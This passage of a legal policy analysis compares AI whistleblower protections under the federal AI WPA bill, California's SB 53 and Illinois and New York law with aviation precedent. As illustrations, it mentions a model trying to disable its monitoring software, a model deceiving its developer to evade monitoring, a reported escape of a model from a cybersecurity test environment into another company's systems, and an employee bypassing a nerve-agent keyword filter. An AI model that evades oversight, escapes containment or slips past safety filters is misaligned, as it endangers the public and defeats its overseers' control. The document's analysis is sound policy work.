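Much of this concern is about who receives the information, and a law can limit the recipients while keeping the danger test. Chambers and MacLean both went to the press. A law that protects only reports to the government or within the company carries much less risk. The ruling on Chambers's budget figure should also reassure employers somewhat, because it suggests that protection for a warning does not extend to every confidential detail an employee includes with it.

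The main argument for a danger test is that hazards often appear before anyone has written a rule about them. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with online file sharing. When Napster launched in 1999, its legality was unclear. By the time the courts had ruled on it, other services were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found these services lawful, and the Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. An employee who had to identify a violation would have been guessing for most of that time.

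Copyright owners could sue for their losses afterward, but damages are a poor remedy for a disaster that kills people. A warning is most valuable before the disaster, which for a new technology may also be before the rules exist. This seems reason enough to accept some uncertainty about which reports qualify, particularly if the law controls who may receive them.

### Rare, severe and distant harms

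Courts have applied the federal danger test in a way that gives the least protection to reports of some of the worst hazards. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit repeated its view that a harm likely to occur soon supports protection much more than one likely "only in the distant future."

Suppose one defect is almost certain to kill ten people this year, and another has a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people at some point in the next 20 years. The second defect would kill 100 people on average, ten times as many as the first, but an employee who reported it would have a weaker claim. The statute requires the danger to be both substantial and specific. The number of potential deaths makes the second danger substantial, but the court ties specificity to likelihood and timing, so even an enormous potential harm may not make up for a low probability.

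This has happened to at least one employee with a serious concern, who warned that the government was losing some of its ability to detect nuclear explosions in space. The Federal Circuit later described the 2017 decision, saying the employee lost for not showing that harm to the public was "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future." The detectors were meant to keep the government ready for a nuclear explosion in space, and nobody could have given a date for one.

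The Senate committee's reactor example is in tension with the later cases. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system may run for decades without an accident, yet the committee wanted to protect the engineer who reported it. One way to reconcile them is to ask when the danger exists instead of when the harm will occur. The reactor is dangerous today if its cooling system could not handle an emergency, even if the emergency never comes. The body armor ruling fits this approach, but the nuclear detection case fits it poorly.

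The Boeing engineer who asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure would have been somewhere in between. Like the reactor engineer, he had identified a component and how it could fail, but Boeing could have argued that a crash was improbable because the pilots would also have to respond too slowly.

An AI researcher could have a harder time. Suppose that in several tests a model tries to disable the software that monitors it. Her report of exactly what it did and how often would be much more specific than a general warning about AI. But nobody has been hurt, and her employer could argue that harm would require the model to do the same thing after release, get past the other safeguards and reach something important. If she adds that such models could escape human control within ten years, that part of her report would resemble Chambers's prediction about the monuments. Bullock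 and Arnold likewise think the AI WPA, which borrows the words "substantial and specific danger," probably won't protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

Gitau and colleagues see an advantage in borrowing this phrase because it comes with three decades of case law, though they also call the standard demanding. Not all of those decisions would bind the judges who hear AI cases, but lawyers for AI companies would certainly cite them. Congress could make the standard less demanding by stating that a sufficiently severe harm can qualify even if it is unlikely or its timing is unknown. It could also follow the railroad statute, which requires an imminent danger only when an employee refuses to work. Either change would protect more warnings that turn out to be wrong, so it would be safest to apply it to reports made to a regulator that can check them.

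## What AI employees may report under the federal bill and state laws

The AI WPA protects reports of violations, reports of danger, and reports of weak security around the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the possible harm is catastrophic. But SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can sometimes report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of state law.

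### Violations of federal law

In the U.S. Senate text, an "AI violation" includes any violation of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. This is broader than AIR21's violation test because the law violated does not have to concern safety. An engineer could report that her company trained a medical model on illegally obtained patient records, even if the model was harmless.

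The words "committed during" could extend the category much further. If a company develops AI every day, any offense it commits occurs during the development of AI, so a literal reading would protect an accountant who reports payroll tax fraud. A court would probably require some connection between the offense and the technology, although the word "or" is an argument against that requirement.

This breadth is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous model, because there is still little federal law on AI safety. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government early access to advanced models for up to 30 days. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Because the framework is voluntary, an employee who reports that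 her company skipped this review is not reporting a violation.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) introduced a mandatory version on November 10. It would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it. If Congress enacted both this bill and the AI WPA, an employee who knew her company had hidden a bad test result from the agency would clearly have a violation to report.

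Until then, she may have to rely on general laws against deception. Federal law forbids companies from misleading investors or deceiving consumers, which may include making false claims about a product's safety. These laws help her only if the company has misled someone.

The AI WPA's first category also leaves out state law, where most of the new rules on frontier AI are. A researcher who told a federal agency that her employer was breaking SB 53 would have no claim under the AI WPA on that ground alone. Gitau and colleagues call this perverse, because the federal law would protect less than some state laws already do. They would add violations of state laws related to AI to the category, and they point out that the federal employees' law covers violations of "any law" without distinguishing federal from state.

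How much the omission matters depends on where the researcher works. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code would still protect her, though she would lose the federal bill's remedies. A colleague in a state with weaker laws might have no protection, even if California's rules applied to the model they both worked on. The gap would mostly close if Congress preempted the state frontier laws.

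### Failure to respond to a danger

The second kind of AI violation is a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The danger test for federal employees does not mention national security. The word "may" should help an employee who can describe a hazard but cannot say it will cause harm.

The danger need not be a sudden disaster. Legal 500 describes chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. If an employee had data showing that her company's chatbot was doing this to many users and that managers had decided not to change it, she would have a good argument that the managers had failed to respond to a danger to public health.

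Gitau and colleagues object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond," which they say is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so they expect years of litigation over the phrase's meaning. They also worry that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. Their amendment would delete the phrase and protect reports of danger regardless of how the company responded.

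The bill's wording partly answers this objection. It protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation, so she does not have to prove the danger or the poor response. Suppose a chemist finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and that her company has responded by filtering a few keywords. She gets past the filter in minutes and tells a federal agency.

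Another team may already have built a much better filter without telling her. The company's response might then have been appropriate, but her belief that it was not would still be reasonable. If the company had done nothing beyond the keyword filter, pointing to it would not help the company much, because other chemists could see that it did not work.

The chemist still needs two reasonable beliefs, while a federal employee needs only one. This causes the most trouble when the company has had no time to respond. Suppose she discovers the problem on Monday and emails her manager that afternoon, and the company fires her on Tuesday. When she sent the email, nobody had failed to respond to the danger, because nobody else knew about it.

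She could argue that she expected a failure. OSHA interprets AIR21 as protecting reports of violations that are likely to occur, and a judge might interpret the AI WPA the same way. But the bill adopts only AIR21's procedures and burdens of proof, and the word "constitutes" suggests a failure that has already happened. She could also argue that the company had failed earlier by not checking whether the model could do this.

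A judge would have good reason to accept one of these arguments. The bill expressly protects reports to supervisors, and many of those reports will be the first a supervisor hears of the danger. But the chemist could not be sure that a judge would do so when she was deciding whether to send the email.

The phrase also causes difficulty when a company has responded carefully but reached a conclusion that the employee thinks is wrong. Managers might hold a review, add safeguards and record why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit refused to let reasonable disagreement over policy defeat a report of danger. A company could use the word "appropriately" to revive that defense by arguing that reasonable people might choose the same response.

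The phrase has some merit because it gives employees less reason to go to the government about a problem that their company is already fixing, and it rewards companies that respond well. But the bill protects reports only to the government and within the company, so an unnecessary report does limited harm.

Gitau and colleagues therefore seem to overstate how much an employee would have to prove, but their amendment would still be worthwhile because it would protect the first person to report a danger. Congress could get the same result by protecting reports of both dangers and failures to respond to them.

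### Security lapses that could let someone steal a model

The AI WPA separately protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability," which is a failure or lapse in security that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. A system is "emerging" if its performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse.

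An engineer might find that dozens of contractors can copy an unreleased model's weights to their own laptops. She can report this without finding a law against it, showing that it endangers the public, or waiting to see what the company does.

The bill therefore clearly protects the engineer if she reports the contractors' access on the day she finds it, even if the security team removes it that evening. It may not protect the chemist who reports the nerve agent instructions just as promptly, although her discovery is much more alarming.

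The category excludes some important security problems. A lapse that exposes a two-year-old model might not qualify, because newer models have overtaken it, even if the old one is still dangerous. Bullock and Arnold read the category as covering the theft of algorithmic secrets as well as model weights, but the bill's definitions make this uncertain. The definitions refer to data systems, software, applications, tools and utilities that use AI, and a document explaining how to train a model is not obviously any of these.

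### Catastrophic danger under SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets covered employees report two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that the developer has created and that stems from a catastrophic risk. The second is a violation of the law's safety chapter.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

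- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An employee can report a danger before any incident occurs and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. But the definition excludes many serious harms. It does not cover a chatbot that contributes to hundreds of mental health crises over a year, because the crises do not result from a single incident. A model that helps someone poison 40 people also falls short of the threshold, unless the employee can show that more people might have been poisoned.

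The $1 billion figure may help employees less than it appears to, because SB 53 requires a danger to public health or safety as well as a catastrophic risk. An AI system that could steal $2 billion from a bank without hurting anyone would present a catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that the system did not endanger public health or safety.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. An employee who thinks the military is using her company's model lawfully but dangerously would probably have to rely on another statute. The AI WPA has no such exclusion.

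The scale of a possible disaster is hard to estimate, and an employer could dispute at length whether an outage would have injured 30 people or 60. The employee's best evidence may be the company's own thresholds and test results. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If its tests show that a model has crossed one, the company will have trouble arguing that an employee had no reason to worry.

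Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI WPA's danger test considerably broader than SB 53's. It does cover smaller harms, but SB 53 is broader in two other ways. First, SB 53 does not require that the company failed to respond to the danger, so it would protect the chemist who reported the nerve agent instructions on Monday if she was a covered employee. Second, its whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to "foundation models," which are general-purpose models of any size. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of her company's smaller models, even though most of the law's safety duties apply only to frontier models.

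### Safety frameworks as a source of violations

An analysis from the California Legislature describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch" approach that relies on transparency. The law requires all frontier developers to publish basic information about each new model and to report critical safety incidents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

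The duty to comply makes some company policies legally binding. A company might promise in its framework not to release a model that exceeds a certain score on a hacking test until an outside team has tested the model's safeguards. If managers release such a model without the outside test, an employee can report a violation. She does not have to decide whether the model is dangerous, just as an aircraft engineer can report a skipped step in a safety management system without showing that the design is unsafe.

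A vague framework can leave an employee with no broken promise to report. SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the protection of unreleased model weights, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company that wrote that it considers outside testing where appropriate could decide that testing was not appropriate without breaking its promise. An employee might argue that managers never considered testing, but they may have discussed it in meetings she did not attend.

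A company can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore adopt weaker terms, release a model under them and publish them a few weeks later. An employee who reported the release in the meantime might be wrong about which version applied, but her belief would be reasonable if she had seen only the version on the company's website.

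A company must not lie about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, even if its framework is vague. If it announces that outside experts have tested a model's defenses against bioweapons misuse when they have not, an employee can report the false statement whether or not the framework required the test. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

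Employees may also report a developer's failure to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during an evaluation designed to produce it. If an employee saw a model do this in ordinary use and learned three weeks later that the company had told nobody, she could report the violation even though the model had hurt no one.

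SB 53 does not require a company to follow internal rules outside its published framework. Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the federal bill should cover failures to follow internal safety and security protocols. She gives the example of OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024, which employees described to the press. As written, the AI WPA would protect a report of rushed testing only if the testing broke federal law or amounted to a failure to respond to a danger.

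Luskin's amendment would be useful because internal rules are often more specific than published ones. It would also give companies a reason to write down fewer internal rules, and employees of companies that did so would need a danger test.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has its own whistleblower section and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same two reportable subjects and figures for catastrophic risk as SB 53, but its definition of that risk covers only frontier models. Developers do not have to publish or follow a safety framework until January 1, 2028, so for the first year employees cannot report a breach of a framework as a violation of the act. From 2028 large developers must also hire independent auditors every year, and an employee could report a company that failed to do so or withheld documents the auditors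 needed.

Most AI employees in Illinois will find the state's general Whistleblower Act more useful, because its danger test doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. SB 315 also amends this act to mention violations of the new AI law. Illinois, like New York, is an exception among states that protect only reports of violations, though Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception.

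New York's RAISE Act had a whistleblower section when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend the law. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, removed that section, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The section is also absent from the list of sections in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

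New York employees must therefore rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects them fairly well. Its danger test does not require the danger to be catastrophic. It also covers violations of law in general, which will include violations of the RAISE Act once that act takes effect.

The amendments also removed a rule that could have helped employees more than the whistleblower section did. The original act barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like aviation's ban on flying an unairworthy aircraft, this rule would have made a sufficiently dangerous release a violation in itself. Under section 740, an employee can still report the danger, but a court may give less weight to a harm that is unlikely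 or far off.

New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" in their safety frameworks how they handle each topic, while California and Illinois require them only to describe how they approach it. A framework that covers outside testing in one vague sentence might violate New York's law for that reason alone. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the act, and more specific rules would give employees more violations to report.

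### How the laws would treat two reports

The first report comes from a hypothetical by Bullock and Arnold. A company's evaluators make alarming findings about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company publicly misrepresents those findings, then releases the model with safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass. An employee gives the real findings to a government agency.

The second comes from an engineer who notices that the environments where her company tests its models' hacking skills are not properly cut off from the internet. Her manager says the team will fix this after the next release. She reports the problem to a federal agency, and the company fires her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident that such a warning might have prevented. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously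 unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The table assumes that both women work for a large frontier developer and are covered employees under SB 53, and that Congress has enacted the AI WPA as introduced. For each state law, it assumes that they work in that state and that any frontier law there has taken effect. The AIR21 row replaces "aviation safety" with "AI safety."

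| Law | Model released with weak safeguards | Poorly isolated test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIR21-style violation test | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| AI WPA | Probably protected | Uncertain, but protected if the flaw could let someone steal the model |
| SB 53 | Probably protected for reporting the false statements; uncertain for the danger | Uncertain; depends on the safety framework and the possible scale of harm |
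| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably protected for reporting the false statements | Uncertain; depends on the safety framework |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Probably protected | Uncertain |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably protected | Probably protected if she honestly believes the public is in danger |

### The released model

An AIR21-style law would probably not protect the first employee because no federal AI safety rule forbids the release. The company may have broken the federal law against deceiving consumers through its public statements, but that law is not about AI safety. OSHA reads AIR21's last category as covering only aviation safety laws, and it would presumably read an AI version as covering only AI safety laws.

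The AI WPA is not limited to safety laws, so she could report the deception as a federal violation. She could also report the company's failure to respond to a danger. The evaluators had identified what the model could do and how, and criminals could use it as soon as the company released it. An attack on critical infrastructure could threaten public safety and national security. The company would argue that its safeguards were an appropriate response, but her colleagues' belief that users could easily bypass them is good evidence that her own belief was reasonable.

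The danger would be harder to report under SB 53. The evaluators expected tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that crippled infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is plausible if, for example, hospitals lost power. The company could also argue that the attack would not fit the definition because a criminal who directed the model was providing human oversight.

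She would do better to report the false statements. SB 53, which California enacted after Bullock and Arnold wrote, forbids a developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. The company could reply that attacks of this size are not catastrophic, so its statements were not about catastrophic risk. That reply would be unconvincing if the company's own framework treated hacking ability as a possible source of catastrophe.

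Reporting the same false statements would probably protect her under section 1102.5. She would be safer telling the agency that the company's public account was false than sending only the test results. In New York or Illinois, she could rely on the danger alone, without meeting any threshold for deaths or damage.

### The test environment

The engineer in the second case would have even less to cite under an AIR21-style test. No general federal rule requires a developer to isolate the environments where it tests models. The main federal computer crime law forbids intentional access without authorization, and a company whose model escapes by accident probably did not intend to break into anything. That law is also not specific to AI safety.

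Under the AI WPA, the engineer can show that the company failed to respond, because her manager knew of the problem and postponed the repair. It is less clear whether the danger was substantial and specific. She has identified a weakness and can explain how a model might use it, as the Army's body armor designer could with the mines. But the model would cause harm only if it tried to leave, found a way out and reached something important. The Hugging Face escape used a vulnerability that nobody knew about, so an engineer who warned of an escape could not have described exactly how it would happen.

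An engineer who gives the same warning now is in a stronger position because she can point to that incident. Her position would be stronger still if her own company's logs showed a model probing the limits of its test environment. Judges have given more weight to dangers that have already caused harm, and these facts would make it harder for the company to dismiss her concern as speculation.

The AI WPA's security category may offer the engineer a simpler claim. It covers lapses that could let a person acquire advanced AI, and no one has necessarily acquired a model that escapes and attacks another company. But a gap that lets a model reach the internet might also let it copy its weights to an outside server or let an intruder steal them. If she reasonably believes either could happen, she is reporting a security vulnerability and does not need to show any danger to the public.

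SB 53's definition closely matches the kind of danger she fears, because it includes both evading a developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. But a break-in at one software company would normally fall far short of the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so she would have to explain why the next escape could be much worse. Her argument would be stronger if the model could reach hospital networks or the power grid.

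Her company's framework could settle whether she can report a violation. It must describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. If the company promised in the framework to test hacking skills only on systems with no internet connection, she can report a violation under both SB 53 and section 1102.5. If it promised only to take reasonable precautions, it will argue that waiting until after the next release was reasonable.

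Under New York's law, she would not have to show a failure to respond or a catastrophic risk, but she would need a reasonable belief that poor isolation posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court might see an attack on a software company as mainly a threat to property. She would have the best chance in Illinois, where an honest belief in the danger seems to be enough.

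## Who may receive a report: employers, regulators and Congress

The employees in both cases above took their concerns to a government agency. If they had gone to a newspaper, most of these laws would probably not have protected them, however serious the hazard. AIR21 protects information a worker gives to "the employer or Federal Government." The AI WPA and SB 53 list more recipients but leave out some that AIR21 would cover.

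### Reports to the employer

A mechanic who finds a worn part usually tells her supervisor first, because the supervisor can keep the aircraft on the ground. OSHA lists complaints to management first among common protected activities under AIR21. If the law protected only reports to the FAA, an airline could fire a worker for telling her supervisor about a problem before she contacted the agency.

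Many internal reports look more like ordinary work than whistleblowing. The U.S. Department of Labor's case digest describes a Southeast Airlines pilot who phoned the company's dispatcher to ask why his aircraft's maximum weight had risen from 105,000 to 108,000 pounds. A captain assured him that the increase complied with FAA rules. The pilot asked for the paperwork by fax, and the captain told him to fly. The pilot refused, and the captain ordered him to turn in his manuals and identification the next day. In 2004 a judge found that the airline had fired him in violation of AIR21.

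AIR21 doesn't require workers to report internally before they go to the government, but it doesn't forbid employers to ask for this. NetJets, a private jet company, had a policy that pilots must inform management before writing up safety issues. Hoffman, an employee, argued that the policy broke an FAA rule. In 2011 the Administrative Review Board held that it could not declare the policy invalid because he had not proved retaliation. A pilot who ignores such a policy and calls the FAA still has a claim if the company punishes her for the call, but she can't use AIR21 to have the policy struck down beforehand. The policy may therefore discourage colleagues who don't know their rights.

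### Whether Congress is part of the "Federal Government"

AIR21 protects reports to the federal government, and Congress is a branch of that government, so on an ordinary reading the law protects a worker who writes to her senator about a violation. OSHA's guide for investigators doesn't address reports to Congress. The government recipients it lists are FAA offices, inspectors and hotlines, and the TSA's hotline, but the list gives only common examples.

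A worker who reports to Congress should probably be protected under AIR21, though she might have to litigate the point. An airline could argue that Congress names itself when it wants to be included, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the railroad statute both expressly protect reports to members and committees of Congress. But Congress passed those provisions after AIR21, and they list the permitted recipients one by one, so they had to name Congress to cover it. AIR21 uses a general phrase that can cover Congress without naming it.

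Testimony at a congressional hearing is harder to fit into AIR21's separate protection for witnesses. That protection covers testimony in "such a proceeding," meaning one that someone has "filed" about a violation, and committees call hearings rather than file them. A witness would do better to argue that her testimony gave information to the federal government, but she would then need a reasonable belief in a violation, which OSHA does not require of witnesses in a proceeding.

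A worker can avoid most of this uncertainty by reporting to her employer or the FAA first, as Boeing engineer Sam Salehpour did before he testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2024.

State agencies and foreign regulators are not part of the federal government. If a Boeing engineer reported a suspected violation only to the European Union's aviation safety agency, she would have to rely on AIR21's protection for a worker who "caused" information to reach the federal government. That protection might apply if the European agency passed her report to the FAA.

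### The recipients in the AI WPA and SB 53

The table applies only if the law covers both the worker and the subject of her report. The SB 53 column concerns catastrophic dangers that involve no violation of law.

| Recipient | AIR21 | AI WPA | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague with power to act | Probably | Yes | Only if also a covered employee |
| Federal regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
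| Federal agency that does not regulate | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| State attorney general | No | Probably | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Probably | Yes | Uncertain |
| Journalist | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The U.S. Senate text explicitly protects information given to any member or committee of Congress, and testimony in "any investigation of Congress." A hearing on a proposed AI law might not count as an investigation, but a witness there would still be protected for giving information to a committee.

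The bill is less clear about whether it protects reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that knows most about advanced models. CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. The AI WPA protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official," the Attorney General, or "a regulatory or law enforcement agency." On a strict reading, a researcher who reported an alarming test result to CAISI would not be protected. A judge might read "regulatory" loosely, since no other agency is a better fit, but it would be safer for Congress to adopt AIR21's wording and protect reports to the federal government as a whole.

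The AI WPA may already protect reports to state agencies, because it omits the word "Federal" that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses to describe a regulatory or law enforcement agency. Gitau and colleagues would remove the doubt by explicitly adding state regulators and state attorneys general. They also propose protecting reports of state law violations.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A company's ethics officer may have authority to investigate but not be a covered employee, because she is not "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents. A report to her might therefore not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI sees some benefit in directing employees to colleagues who work on these risks, because they are the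 best placed to assess a report. That benefit justifies encouraging such reports, but it doesn't justify leaving an employee unprotected when she picks the wrong colleague.

The institute also warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. This matters most to an employee who is worried about a danger that breaks no law. If she is reporting a violation, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects her when she gives information to any public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, which should include a congressional committee.

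Neither the AI WPA nor SB 53 requires an employee to report internally first. New York's section 740 generally requires a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions including one for an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety. Notice gives the company a chance to fix the problem quietly, but the company also learns which employee is about to go to the government.

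### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to set up an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic dangers and violations of the act. According to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must also give summaries of the reports and responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates.

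The quarterly summaries may be the most useful part of the system. At Boeing, the engineer in charge of the MAX approved the MCAS redesign without knowing about the simulator test or the single sensor. Under a process like California's, a manager who received a report about either would have had to pass it upward, though this would not have guaranteed that the engineer found out. The monthly updates also help, because an employee who hears that nothing has happened can take her concern to the attorney general. To send these updates, the company needs a way to reply to employees who report anonymously.

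The Institute for Law & AI expects companies to be able to work out who wrote many of the anonymous reports made under SB 53, especially if only covered employees have access to the reporting process, and the act does not expressly forbid them to try. If only four people have seen an evaluation result, for example, the company can infer that one of them probably wrote the report about it. The act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not specify who should run it. If the company's own lawyers run it, they owe their duties to the company, not to the employee.

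SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using the channel than for suing over retaliation. According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, a covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or a violation. To sue for retaliation, she needs reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry can therefore use the channel as the legislature intended and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires her. The legislature could fix this by applying the good-faith standard to retaliation for reports made through the channel. Because these reports stay inside the company, protecting mistaken ones would do the company little harm.

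### Disclosures to the press

A journalist is neither the employer nor the federal government. A worker who talks to one could argue that she "caused" her information to reach the FAA because FAA officials read newspapers. Two Boeing auditors made a similar argument under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the company fired them for speaking to a Seattle newspaper. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected the argument and held that the act protects reports only to the recipients it names. That decision is not binding in AIR21 cases, but an airline would rely on it.

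The AI WPA does not mention the press. SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure either, even when the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues object that this leaves an employee with an all-or-nothing choice: she can stay within official channels that aren't working, or go public and lose her protection. They would protect a public disclosure if any of three conditions applied:

- The employee had already reported internally or externally, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
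- She reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believed that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Disclosures of classified information would not qualify. The conditions are close to those in the European Union's whistleblower directive. The federal employees' law protected several of Teresa Chambers's statements to the *Washington Post*, so Gitau and colleagues overstate when they call protection for direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. Such protection would still be a large change for private companies.

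They present the proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, because it would let companies innovate while employees alert the public to serious risks. But an agency can check a claim before anyone acts on it and can keep trade secrets confidential, which is no longer possible once a newspaper has published them.

Security is a better objection to protecting disclosures to the press than trade secrets are. Suppose an employee tells a reporter that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, and includes the prompts that get past its filter. The warning might be accurate, but publishing the prompts could be disastrous. The exclusion for classified information would not help, because a private company's test results usually aren't classified. The proposal should at least limit protection to the details the public needs to understand the warning.

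The third condition, futility, could also make the other two redundant. An AI company employee can often reasonably say that reporting a lawful danger is futile, because no agency has clear power to act on it. Going public would then not really be a last resort. The first condition is much easier to defend, because it gives the company and the government a chance to respond. Congress could adopt it together with the exception for imminent danger and leave out futility.

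### How the FAA follows up

In aviation, a report to the government reaches an agency that can act on it. The FAA tells workers to report violations to the nearest Flight Standards District Office, to its hotline or, for manufacturing problems, to the section that oversees certificates. It can investigate and, if necessary, fine a company, revoke its certificate or ground its aircraft.

The FAA also learns about hazards from the Labor Department's notices of retaliation complaints. Each notice includes the substance of the worker's evidence, and OSHA later sends its findings. The FAA's investigation is separate from OSHA's, so the FAA can look into the hazard whether or not the worker wins her employment case.

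This separation mattered in the case of the Chinese employee who raised concerns about aircraft parts. The Administrative Review Board rejected his retaliation claim in 2019 because he worked in China, but it noted that the FAA had been told of the matter and had investigated it. The separation also applies to deadlines. A worker has 90 days to complain to OSHA about retaliation but can report the safety problem to the FAA after that, although a long delay may make enforcement harder.

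The FAA also helps enforce the Labor Department's orders in employment cases. If an employer disobeys an order, the two agencies must consult, and the FAA can fine the employer, according to the statute's text on OSHA's website. An airline that disobeyed an order to reinstate a mechanic could therefore be fined by the agency that licenses it to fly.

### Who would investigate an AI hazard

No agency has this combination of powers over AI. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and Congress had not created one by the start of December. CAISI relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. If it received a report that a model had hidden dangerous abilities, it could ask the developer for access to test for them, but Congress has not given it the power to demand the company's internal results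 or block a release.

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company that deceives consumers about a model's safety, and the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. If a danger breaks no law, a congressional committee may be the most powerful recipient of a report, because it can subpoena documents and question executives in public, though it cannot order a company to change its model. Protecting reports to Congress is therefore more important for AI employees than for aviation workers, who can usually go to the FAA.

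California's attorney general can do more, but mainly when a company has broken the law. Large developers that violate SB 53 can't ignore the office, because they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office also runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. But the institute sees no clear mandate for the office to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

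Suppose a covered employee tells the office that a model gives usable nerve agent instructions. State lawyers could compare her account with the company's safety framework and public statements, and sue if the company had broken a promise or misled the public. If the framework was vague and the company had said nothing false, they could do little but pass on the warning.

California's Office of Emergency Services must set up ways to report critical safety incidents and catastrophic risk assessments, according to AGORA's summary of SB 53. The institute finds that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior. Reporting to the office is also risky for an employee, because it is not on SB 53's list of recipients for reports of catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 protects her if she tells the office about a violation, such as her company's failure to report an incident,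 but not if she tells it about a lawful danger. Adding the office to the list would close this gap.

The institute recommends that both state offices get access to specialist expertise. The Labor Department would also need it under the AI WPA, because OSHA's investigators would have to decide whether a researcher reasonably believed that a model was dangerous, without an agency like the FAA to consult about the technology.

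Congress could partly fill this gap by requiring the Labor Department to forward the safety allegations in each AI complaint to CAISI, with protection for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. CAISI still could not force a company to act, but it might notice if employees at three developers reported the same problem. If the FRONTIER Act passes, its under secretary for AI security would be a more suitable recipient. Congress would then also need to require a review of these complaints, because the bill lets the under secretary decline to review reports from the public.

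## Proving retaliation, remedies and secrecy agreements

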